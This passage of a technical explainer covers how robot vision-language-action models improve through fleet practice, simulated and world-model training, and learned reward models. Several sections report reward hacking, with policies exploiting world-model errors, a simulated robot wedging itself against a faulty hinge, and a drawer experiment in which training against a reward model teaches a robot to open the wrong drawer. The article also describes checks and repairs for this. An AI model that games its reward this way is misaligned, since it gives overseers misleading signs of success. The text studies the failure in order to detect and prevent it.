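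A real robot model departs from this ideal because it learns from a limited number of attempts, its stored recordings come from several earlier versions of the policy, and the network only approximates what it imitates. Uneven data may also play a part, since a robot that often succeeds supplies more successful recordings than one that struggles, and equal sampling then gives more weight to situations the policy already handles well. Leaving out the original demonstrations and corrections may make this worse, because nothing in the new data stops the model from losing skills it learned from people. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately.

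Other settings mattered almost as much as the matching. Without the extra second on each side of a matched stretch, success fell to 57.5%, lower than with no matching. Changing the factor from 0.88 to 0.8 reduced success to 70.8%, and raising it to 0.95 reduced success to 82.5%. Success was 75.0% when new weights went out every 100 training steps and 80.0% when they went out every 1,500. Of the six variations, only two ended above the starting policy, one of them by a single success in 120 attempts. Matching clearly helped in this experiment, but a company using it on a new task might have to search for settings that work. All these variations used 16 robots, and a larger fleet might be less sensitive to the settings.

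### What a robot can't learn from its own successes

Russo's formula also shows the method's main limitation, which is that an action the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, as in Li and Levine's method. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated rounds of exact imitation approach the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. The policy can't improve where it starts with no chance of success.

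Progress can also be slow when two actions are almost equally good. In one of Russo's examples, a policy chooses equally often between two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A round of imitation raises overall success from 50% to 50.005%, only a hundredth of the possible gain.

The theory in *Learning from Fleet Experience* explains why it helps to concentrate on common failures. It treats a task as a series of independent stages, such as reaching, grasping and inserting. If stage k fails with probability φₖ, the chance of completing the whole task is

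J = (1 − φ₁) · (1 − φ₂) · … · (1 − φₙ)

A small amount of training on a successful action from stage k then raises J in proportion to J · φₖ². If inserting a plug fails 40% of the time and setting down the phone fails 10% of the time, training on a successful insertion would help 16 times as much as training on a successful placement (0.4² / 0.1² = 16), but equal sampling would train on both equally often.

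The result covers one small update. It assumes that practice on one stage doesn't affect the others and that the matching gives more weight to stages that fail more often. The three-second clips may not always give those stages more weight, since a mistake in one stage can cause a failure in another.

The same equations show how little the method can discover. If the starting policy never completes the task, J is zero and so is the benefit of training. The theory also keeps the mix of successful actions within each stage fixed, so in this model a robot can learn to insert the plug more often but can't come to prefer a better way of inserting it. Russo's formula does allow such a change if the robot already uses both ways, as the lid example shows.

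These limits are less strict for a real network, which can produce movements slightly different from those it has imitated. A large fleet also records more rare successes. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in their run, or about 100 each. If a useful way of closing the lid turned up once in 1,000 attempts, 16 robots making 100 attempts each would record it once or twice, and 96 robots about ten times. Every robot could then learn from those recordings, even if it had never closed the lid that way itself.

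The experiments don't show whether fleet learning works when success is rare, because the lowest success rate it started from was 60%, on phone charging. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy had succeeded in only 2 of 120 attempts. At that rate, 9,834 attempts would contain about 160 successes, which might have been enough to learn from, but the researchers first used human corrections to raise success to 79.2%. The results therefore support using fleet learning to make a mostly working robot reliable, but not to replace human teaching at the start.

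Like Learning While Deploying, Collective Experience Learning does not reward robots for working carefully. Here, a slow success also counts as much as a quick one. To change that, operators would need to record more than success or failure.

If the robots' own recordings don't contain a movement they need, it has to come from somewhere else. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the VLA and uses reinforcement learning to train small networks that take over where it fails. These networks can try actions that the VLA would not have chosen, as RL Token's actor did when it learned to wiggle an Ethernet plug. Their attempts become training data for the VLA. This can add successes that the recordings lacked, but it requires reinforcement learning, which Collective Experience Learning did not need.

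## Practising in simulations built from real robot data

Adding robots speeds up practice, but each robot still makes one attempt at a time, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Some researchers would rather do most of the trial and error in simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robot learning will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation.

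### Vedder's comparison with language models

Developers first trained language models to imitate text from the web, then examples that people wrote for the purpose. Vedder blames imitation for some of the models' best-known faults. When a model lacks the answer, a confident guess gives a lower training error than an expression of doubt because it looks more like the right answer. Chat models also treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Vedder credits reinforcement learning, in which a model works through a problem and is scored on the result, with mostly removing these faults. He says it now accounts for most of the computing used in training.

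Vedder thinks robotics is still at the imitation stage, in which laboratories collect demonstrations and then fix the remaining mistakes with human corrections, as in DAgger. He considers it untenable for people to correct a model on every new task until it is reliable, and robotics has no equivalent of the web to supply cheap recordings. That leaves reinforcement learning, and he has "a high degree of confidence" that it will take place in conventional simulators built from real scenes. These simulators calculate how objects move from properties such as shape, weight and friction.

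There are strong practical reasons to practise in simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company's argument for its own product, points out that every real attempt takes hardware time and that people must reset objects, recover from failures and maintain the machines. A simulator can restore the starting scene instantly and run thousands of copies at once, and a simulated robot's mistakes cause no physical damage. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) adds that results are easier to reproduce and that nobody has to look after thousands of robots wearing out at different rates. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk. Figure said it gathered years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment.

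A simulator can also supply the steady stream of fresh attempts that PPO lacked in the comparison with Recap.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because simulated shirts only approximate real ones. A robot may learn things from folding them that don't work on real shirts, whereas a language model practises real algebra, so what it learns also holds outside training.

### Rebuilding a real scene

*ConCent* (2026) starts from a single demonstration and recreates a real scene in simulation. A policy learns there by reinforcement learning, receiving information about the objects directly instead of camera images. That policy can't run on a real robot, so *ConCent* records its simulated attempts, uses other networks to make the recordings look like real video, and trains a VLA on them for use on a real robot.

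Simulated practice has already improved real robots. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trained a small correction network entirely in simulation and added it to a VLA on a real arm. Average success over five tasks rose from 42% to 76% with no further training. The network takes the objects' positions as input, and training added random errors to those positions so that it would tolerate imperfect measurements. *VLaRL* (2026) also adds simulation-trained corrections to a frozen VLA, and reports real-world gains on all four tasks with both models tested. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (2026) instead trains the VLA itself in simulation while it continues to imitate real demonstrations. Success on four real tasks was 20 percentage points higher for π0.5 and 24 points higher for an older model, OpenVLA.

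People still have to build each simulation by hand, which *TacCoRL* (2026) lists as a limitation. AI agents may take over some of this work. In *RIFT* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built simulations of real cabinets, each from a single photograph. Researchers then took policies trained in these simulations and tested them on a real robot. They concluded that a simulated cabinet needs to match the real one's shape and movement as well as its appearance.

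### Letting a network imagine the attempt

A world model does the simulator's job without anyone specifying weights or friction. It is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after a given action. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use one to improve π0.5, and use π0.5's real attempts to improve the world model in turn. Each round has five steps:

1. A real robot arm makes 50 attempts at each of five kinds of task, and people record which ones succeed.
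2. The world model trains on these recordings. It receives the current images, the recorded action chunk and a noisy version of the frames that followed, and learns to recover the clean frames.
3. π0.5 practises inside the world model. It receives a real starting image and outputs a chunk, the world model predicts the next images, and π0.5 responds to those. This produces 500 imagined attempts per task.
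4. A reward model picks out the imagined attempts that look successful.
5. π0.5 trains to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

The advantage over fleet learning is that the policy can try again from exactly the same situation. In one real attempt, the robot failed to pick up a scoop. From the first image of that attempt, Guo and colleagues generated many imagined attempts, each with different movements, and could search them for successes. The movements still come from π0.5, so this search only finds movements the policy already makes occasionally.

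After collecting 25 demonstrations per task, Guo and colleagues ran two rounds totalling 500 real attempts and 5,000 imagined ones. They compared the resulting policy with one that imitated only the successes from the same number of real attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, from 50 tests per task.

| Task | Before practice | Real only, two rounds | Real and imagined, one round | Real and imagined, two rounds |
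|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62 | 88 | 80 | 92 |
| Wiping marks off a whiteboard | 46 | 76 | 72 | 86 |
| Opening a book | 56 | 82 | 80 | 86 |
| Scooping snacks into a bowl | 44 | 74 | 72 | 92 |
| Drawing a circle | 22 | 56 | 68 | 78 |
| Average | 46.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 86.8 |

One round with imagined attempts worked about as well as two rounds without them, which saved roughly 250 real attempts. But the comparison policy was not trained on its failures, whereas VLAW used failures to train its world model. A method such as Recap, which also trains on failures, might have narrowed the gap. This was also a laboratory experiment in which people still had to reset the scene and judge the real attempts.

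*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) proposes a world model that predicts the VLA's internal image features instead of generating video. The policy would earn reward for getting closer to the features of a picture of the finished task. This is a concept paper without results. It proposes keeping imagined attempts short and the policy close to its pretrained behaviour, to guard against the two main weaknesses of imagined practice.

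### Errors that grow with the length of the attempt

A world model uses its own predictions as input, so its errors compound much as a robot's do. Suppose each imagined second has a 98% chance of staying accurate. A 70-second attempt would stay accurate to the end only 24% of the time, compared with 70% for an attempt a quarter as long.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to pack a phone into a box, a task of about 70 seconds. In long attempts imagined by the world model, objects drifted or vanished, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. *WoVR+* therefore split the task into four stages and started imagined attempts from real recordings of the beginning of each stage. After this training, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 real attempts, up from 6 of 20. When imagined attempts instead started at the beginning of the task,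 with a reward for each completed stage, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20.

Short attempts alone weren't enough. When Zhou and colleagues had the model practise each stage only as often as full attempts reached it, the robot succeeded just 4 times in 20, mostly because it failed to close the lid. The best version gave all four stages equal practice.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, keep imagined attempts even shorter, at no more than two action chunks. Such an attempt rarely reaches the end of a task, so they use a value function to judge whether a chunk made progress:

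A = (average predicted value over the imagined frames) − (value now)

If the value is 0.40 now and averages 0.46 over the imagined frames, the advantage is +0.06. The policy then learns from labelled chunks, as in Recap. But if a mistake's effects appear only a minute later, the imagined frames don't show them, so the value function has to assign a lower value before they appear.

### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

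World models tend to be too optimistic because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, warn that a policy looks better than it is when imagined attempts succeed where the robot would fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect by comparing predicted outcomes with those in a simulator. According to a line fitted to an ordinary world model's predictions, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. Extra training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

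Training can amplify the effect of a small error in the world model. Suppose a robot picks up a scoop by the handle in 80% of attempts and by the rim in 20%. The handle grip succeeds 60% of the time and the rim grip 10%. The world model's training data contains no examples of the rim slipping, so the model predicts that the rim grip succeeds 90% of the time. If the policy is trained to imitate imagined successes, it uses the rim grip 27% of the time after one round and 36% after two. Over those two rounds, its success rate rises from 66% to 71% in the world model but falls from 50% to 42% on the real robot.

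Conventional simulators have the same weakness. The Tech (2024) describes a virtual robot that was meant to open a microwave. One hinge in the simulation was slightly misaligned, and the robot exploited this by wedging itself into the base of the oven instead of opening the door normally.

The most direct remedy is to train the world model on real failures. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in their world model, using 50 clips in which the robot handled an object. When the model had trained only on demonstrations, it wrongly predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips that had ended in failure. After it had also trained on the robot's own attempts, it made this mistake in only one. The world model needs new recordings as the policy changes, because the policy may drift towards movements that the model predicts badly. For this reason, *WoVR* (2026), which Zhou and colleagues extended,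 collects some real attempts partway through training.

Other methods filter out or penalise imagined attempts that look unrealistic. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) adapts VLAW to keep an imagined attempt only if it makes progress and its motion matches the commands. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises attempts that appear to contain invented outcomes. It averaged 63.7% success in simulation, 2.8 percentage points more than the next-best method, but the best penalty varied from task to task.

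A policy that explores by randomly changing each movement in a chunk separately makes the arm jitter, which can degrade the world model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues instead shifted all the movements in a chunk by the same random amount. In simulated tests from random starting positions, this raised the final success rate from 74% to 92% on one task and from 86% to 94% on another.

### Cloth, liquids and rare failures

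Researchers who train on real robots argue that simulation is least reliable where robots most need practice. *VLA-Precision* (2026) cites the gap between simulation and reality as a reason to train on the robot itself. Lee notes that simulated practice works less well for many tasks than for walking. In *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026), a real arm pushed cubes along paths planned in simulation. The arm strayed up to 2.8 centimetres from the planned path before contact and up to 3.3 centimetres during contact. The researchers suspect the error grew partly because their simulation left out friction and the cubes' mass.

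Cloth is even harder to simulate. *SimWeaver* (2026) shows that grasping a garment fails in one common simulator and that cloth passes through solid objects in another. The researchers built their own simulator to fix these faults, so the problem may be a matter of engineering rather than a fundamental limit. TacCoRL's developers say liquids and very soft objects would need additional modelling.

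*Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly objects that world models have difficulty generating realistic images of folding clothes and moving fluids. Evidence has begun to contradict this for cloth. RISE improved a robot that puts clothes into a backpack and zips it up, and VLAW's robot wiped a whiteboard with a tissue. Neither was tested on liquids.

The objection about rare failures is harder to answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their world model can produce physically implausible results in rare situations. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance that 500 recordings contain no example of it. The world model would then have to predict the fault's effects without an example, and 5,000 practice runs in the simulation wouldn't make that prediction more accurate. Engineers can add faults to a conventional simulator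 by hand, but only those they have thought of.

### Evidence that compares the two routes

RISE provides the closest comparison on real robots. Yang and colleagues started every method from π0.5 and gave each a similar computing budget. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Sorting bricks on a moving belt | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 35 | 30 | 35 |
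| Human corrections (DAgger) | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| PPO | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| DSRL | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recap, rerun on π0.5 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

RISE and Recap learned from the same real recordings, and RISE then practised in imagination. The result therefore shows that imagined practice can get more out of existing recordings, but not that it beats collecting another few hundred real attempts, which is how Recap is meant to continue. A separate test on the bricks also supports the claim that imagined practice helps, because success fell from 70% to 35% when Yang and colleagues left out all the imagined data. The robot needed real data too. It succeeded 5% of the time when real data made up 10% of the training mix, and 50% of the time when it made up 60%.

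Zhou and colleagues compared training in a world model with direct practice, using a conventional simulator in place of the real world. On two tasks, training in the world model raised success from 71% to 92% and from 73% to 94%. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator reached 69% and 79% with the same number of attempts, and 95% and 99% without that limit. On this evidence, a world model is a good substitute when real attempts are scarce, though unlimited direct practice still works slightly better.

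Neither comparison tests Vedder's proposal, because both use learned world models for the imagined practice. The real-robot gains from conventional simulators are mostly measured against imitation learning, so they don't show whether the same effort put into practising on the robot would have achieved more.

Simulated practice can also take a lot of compute. Preparing RISE's world model for a single task takes about 770 chip-hours, after another 2,700 for general pretraining, while a typical round of Recap takes about 200. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how much robot time and the people who reset the scene cost. For settings where real attempts are expensive, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends practising mostly in the world model, with occasional real attempts to correct it and check the results.

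## Reward models that judge the robot, and the wrong-drawer experiment

A robot's practice attempts have to be scored. In Recap and Collective Experience Learning, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, so the amount of practice depends on how many attempts they can watch. A reward model is a learned network that scores attempts in place of a person. With a reliable one, a robot could practise overnight, and nobody would have to inspect every shirt it folded in a customer's home.

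A survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), notes that language models already learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers, and that robots need an equally dependable check to do the same. Wan and colleagues explain that this is hard because a computer can check a sum or run a program, but it usually has to infer from imperfect camera images whether a robot has finished a task. Engineers can write rules for this, such as tracking coloured pixels in part of the image, but these rules are fragile and apply to only one task. Wan and colleagues compared roughly 150 ways of judging robots, including human judges, and found that when judgments were cheaper and more frequent, a high score was weaker evidence of success at the task.

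### Predicting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, had a robot model grade its own practice. They took a 3-billion-parameter vision-language network and trained it on demonstrations to do two things: output the next action and predict how many steps remained until the goal. They then made two copies. One practised, and the other stayed frozen and scored the practice with

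r = d(now) − d(next)

where d is the predicted number of remaining steps. If a robot lines up a peg with a socket and the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the reward is +3. If it then drops the peg and the prediction jumps to 80, the reward is −43. Before discounting, the rewards add up to the total fall in d over the attempt, so a robot can't build up a high score by dropping the peg and picking it up again. An attempt counts as a success once d falls below a small threshold.

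Recap's value function makes a similar prediction, but here the frozen copy also determines whether each attempt counts as a success. This let one operator look after three or four real robots as they practised pushing blocks around a table for about 20 hours. The operator stepped in only to put back fallen blocks and to shuffle the blocks on any table that hadn't been shuffled for five minutes. Success rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%. The robots also practised pushing a toy banana, which did not appear in their demonstrations. In about eight hours, two robots improved from 63% to 85% and learned to push the banana at its middle or tips so that it didn't spin.

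The method has trouble when the cameras can't see the result. In a simulated two-arm task, no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers had to add a bonus based on information from the simulator.

### Comparing two pictures

VLAC, described by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, receives two pictures and an instruction, and estimates how much closer the second picture is to the goal. Its training labels come from the timing of successful videos:

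c = (j − i) / (T − i)

Here i and j are the times of the two pictures, and T is the length of the video. In a 60-second video, going from second 20 to second 30 covers 10 of the remaining 40 seconds, so the label is 25%. Swapping the pictures gives a negative label. Because these labels require no record of anyone's movements, Zhai and colleagues could use more than 3,000 hours of video of people as well as 1,200 hours of robot data. In 5% of cases they paired the pictures with an unrelated instruction and set the label to zero.

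In the robot experiments, an 8-billion-parameter VLAC scored the attempts and decided when the task was done, while a 2-billion-parameter version practised the tasks. The smaller model writes its actions as text, so it could learn with ordinary PPO. The success rate on four tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice, rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Eight robots practising together reached 80% success at moving a bowl in about 25 minutes.

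These figures are rough because each comes from only ten trials. Nine successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The robots also needed nearly 100 human demonstrations at the start. Zhai and colleagues report that training was often unstable, and that if a robot went too long without a success, its policy deteriorated until recovery was nearly impossible. Even with a reward model scoring the attempts, people could improve the results by adding demonstrations or resetting the robot to difficult positions, which raised average final success from 88% to between 93% and 98%.

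### Scoring many tasks and robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide one reward model for many robots. The model scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failure examples from them. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to placing the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short.

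The 8-billion-parameter version was off by an average of 0.67 points on 2,831 recordings with human-checked scores. This was the best result among 22 models, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, at 0.69. Without the altered examples, the average error of the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then used DSRL, which chooses the starting noise for a frozen policy, to train a real robot arm with different judges. The table gives success rates from 20 trials.

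| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human scoring did, but it still trailed human scoring by 25 points on the monkey task. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to how well it will train a robot.

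Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Robometer* that RoboReward often gave top scores to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, a fault that an average error can hide. These scores ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake. Their model, Robometer, learns to estimate progress and the probability of success, and to predict which of two attempts better follows an instruction. The comparisons make failures useful for training even when nobody has labeled how far each attempt got. Robometer is also trained on videos of one task paired with the instruction for another, for which it learns to predict no progress. The training set contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

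In a test on a real arm, DSRL with Robometer as the reward model raised π0's success at one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a second, two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70%. People only had to reset the scene.

The quantity a reward model estimates may also matter. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained separate networks to estimate progress, recognise completion and compare two moments. In simulation, all three improved policies beyond what imitation achieved. Progress scores worked best, but fell short of a reward computed from the simulator's information.

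### High scores without success

Reward hacking means learning behaviour that scores well without doing what was intended. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. In a simulated assembly task with a nut, they used a general vision-language model as the judge, and it often reported success before the robot had finished. During practice, the robot's reward rose while its true success rate stayed at zero.

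They fix this by automatically rewording the judge's instruction until the judge makes fewer mistakes on a handful of demonstrations. The search weights the rate of correctly rejected failures 100 times as heavily as the rate of correctly recognised successes, because a robot can learn to exploit false reports of success. Taken to an extreme, this weighting would produce a judge that never reports success, so they repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best wording.

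An engineer who measured true success would notice this kind of reward hacking at once, but it is harder to notice when true success also improves, as it did in an experiment in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out and fails to open the middle one, Luo and colleagues count the attempt as a "wrong-object failure".

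They trained the robot's policy with PPO for 5,040 practice attempts per run. After each attempt, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer" and estimated the probability of success, which was used as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same starting policy on the true outcome, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened in the simulator. They tested each trained policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

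Before practice, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Reward during practice | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True outcome | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs with Robometer and all three with RoboReward increased both success and the error. With the true outcome as the reward, success also rose, but the error did not clearly rise, since its 1.6-point change was within the 3.6-point margin of error. This suggests that the reward models caused the rise in the error, because the task, training method and starting policy were the same.

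The Robometer paper recommends a different reward for online learning, which combines progress scores with a rule that ends the attempt once the estimated chance of success exceeds 60%. When Luo and colleagues also tried this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures exceeded the 60% threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes.

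The error also appeared on a real robot arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each kind of policy, with no further training on the robot. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true outcome. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The success rate was 10.8% for the starting policy, 17.5% after training with Robometer and 20.0% after training on the true outcome.

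Luo and colleagues used diffusion policies, which turn noise into movements much as flow-matching models do. They trained each policy for a single task and did all the reinforcement learning in simulation. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can teach this error, but not how often that would happen in a VLA updated during use. Liang and colleagues' test with π0 is a partial counterexample, because practice with Robometer reduced errors such as moving the wrong object.

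### Why success and the error rise together

The explanation starts with a formula for the best policy under a reward when training also penalises moving away from the old policy. Learning While Deploying aims for a policy of the same form. Each outcome's share of attempts is multiplied by an exponential of its score:

new share = old share · exp(r/β) / (the sum of this product over all outcomes)

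Here r is the outcome's score, and a smaller β makes training push harder towards high scores. The example below uses β = 0.5, illustrative scores and the starting shares from the drawer experiment. Every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, to keep the sum short.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(r/β) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 28% |
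| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 21% |
| Any other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 51% |

The products add up to 2.02, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer attempts both rise, even though the reward model scores successes higher. Wrong-drawer attempts only need an above-average score to gain share, and the average here is just 0.32 because most of the starting policy's attempts achieve little and score badly. Robometer's real averages were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

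Luo and colleagues saw this when they compared the same starting conditions before and after training a second policy, which had already practised against reward models. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed without opening the wrong drawer became successes, and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-drawer failures, so the robot was mostly replacing useless attempts with ones that looked purposeful.

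Harder training can make things much worse if the error has the highest score. If the wrong drawer scores 0.65 and β = 0.02, its share would be 91% and success would fall to 9%. Something similar happened when Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector to choose its starting noise from 24 options. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer monitoring the success rate would notice that drop, but would miss a milder case in which successes rise along with wrong-drawer failures.

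The formula can only change how often the robot does things it already does, while training a whole network can also create new behaviour. For the main Robometer experiment, the formula predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points. They actually rose by 10.2 points across all eight runs, including three repeats.

### Why overall accuracy hides the fault

A common way to test a reward model is to pick a success and a failure at random, many times, and measure how often the success scores higher. A perfect model would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the failure was always a wrong-drawer failure, which is barely better than guessing.

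The overall figure is an average over the different kinds of failure. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or 17%. Robometer scored 0.914 at telling successes from the rest:

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall figure would still have been 0.76, because most of the test's failures are easy. But training concentrates on attempts with high scores, where Robometer is least reliable.

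Luo and colleagues also rescored the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those of it opening the top drawer averaged only 0.60. Robometer's score depended on whether a drawer had opened, but not on whether it was the right one. Its training with mismatched instructions evidently wasn't enough to teach this distinction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

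This also limits what Lee and colleagues' correlation can show. They found that more accurate reward models tended to produce more successful policies, but a more accurate model could still make a particular mistake more common. Wan and colleagues list three ways that researchers validate a model that judges a robot: its agreement with human labels, the performance of the policy it trains, and its behaviour under reward hacking. Robometer would have passed ordinary versions of the first two tests on the drawer task.

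### Predicting the error before training

If the explanation is right, the starting policy's attempts alone should show which errors will grow. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby.

The rule needs a change for this task because the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the right cube. The score to beat was that of a correct stack, rather than the average over all attempts. Robometer also tended to give higher scores when the robot picked up a cube from the lower position, even if it was the wrong cube. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training with Robometer.

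| Position of the right cube | Colour of the decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Lower | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Nearly the same red or blue, mixed | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks, so Robometer's scores caused the increase in them. In the other two, training on Robometer's scores raised success to 88% and 84%. A reward model that is safe to train on in one layout can therefore be harmful when two cubes swap places.

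Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before practice begins:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make the error more common.

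The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven the prediction was made before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. It also works with real video if people do the labelling. On the robot arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all the policy's attempts, which correctly signals trouble.

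The check still requires someone to work out which attempts an error could replace. In the second cube arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, compared with 0.73 for correct stacks and 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts instead of with correct ones would have raised a false alarm. The check also covers only mistakes that someone thought to label and that the starting policy already makes, so it would miss a new way to fool the reward model that the robot learned later.

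### Repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Training more gently or stopping early therefore reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them.

To correct the undeserved scores, they remove the movement of the wrong objects from the frames that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, render the camera frames again and give those to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm moving beside a drawer that stays closed. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

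Training on these scores worked about as well as training on the true outcome. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.9 points, within the margin of error. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and the success rates were about the same.

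Luo and colleagues tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward for any attempt that moved an unnamed object by more than a millimetre. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Robots usually nudge another drawer while opening the right one, so nearly all the successful attempts went unrewarded.

The repair needs a simulator that records where everything is, so it wouldn't work for a robot practising in a real kitchen with only camera images. It could suit methods that practise in conventional simulators before the robot is deployed. It also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the new frames show the glass still standing, so the robot's reward doesn't fall. A household robot would need a separate penalty for such damage.

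Luo and colleagues also used outcome labels to correct the reward. They trained a small classifier on 384 simulated attempts labelled as successes or failures, then multiplied its output by Robometer's score. Further training with this combined reward, starting from the policy that had already practised against reward models, raised success by 15.5 points with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures. The classifier alone did just as well, so including Robometer's score had no measurable benefit.

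People could label a few hundred real attempts in the same way, with far less work than judging every attempt. But the labelled set included attempts by policies already trained against learned rewards, so the classifier had examples of some of the mistakes that such training produces. A robot that keeps learning after delivery would keep making new mistakes, and someone would have to label those too.

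## Whether updated models forget what they could do before

Even a perfect reward would only measure performance on the task the robot is practising. A VLA stores many skills in the same weights, so training the robot to handle shirt collars better could make it worse at folding towels. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

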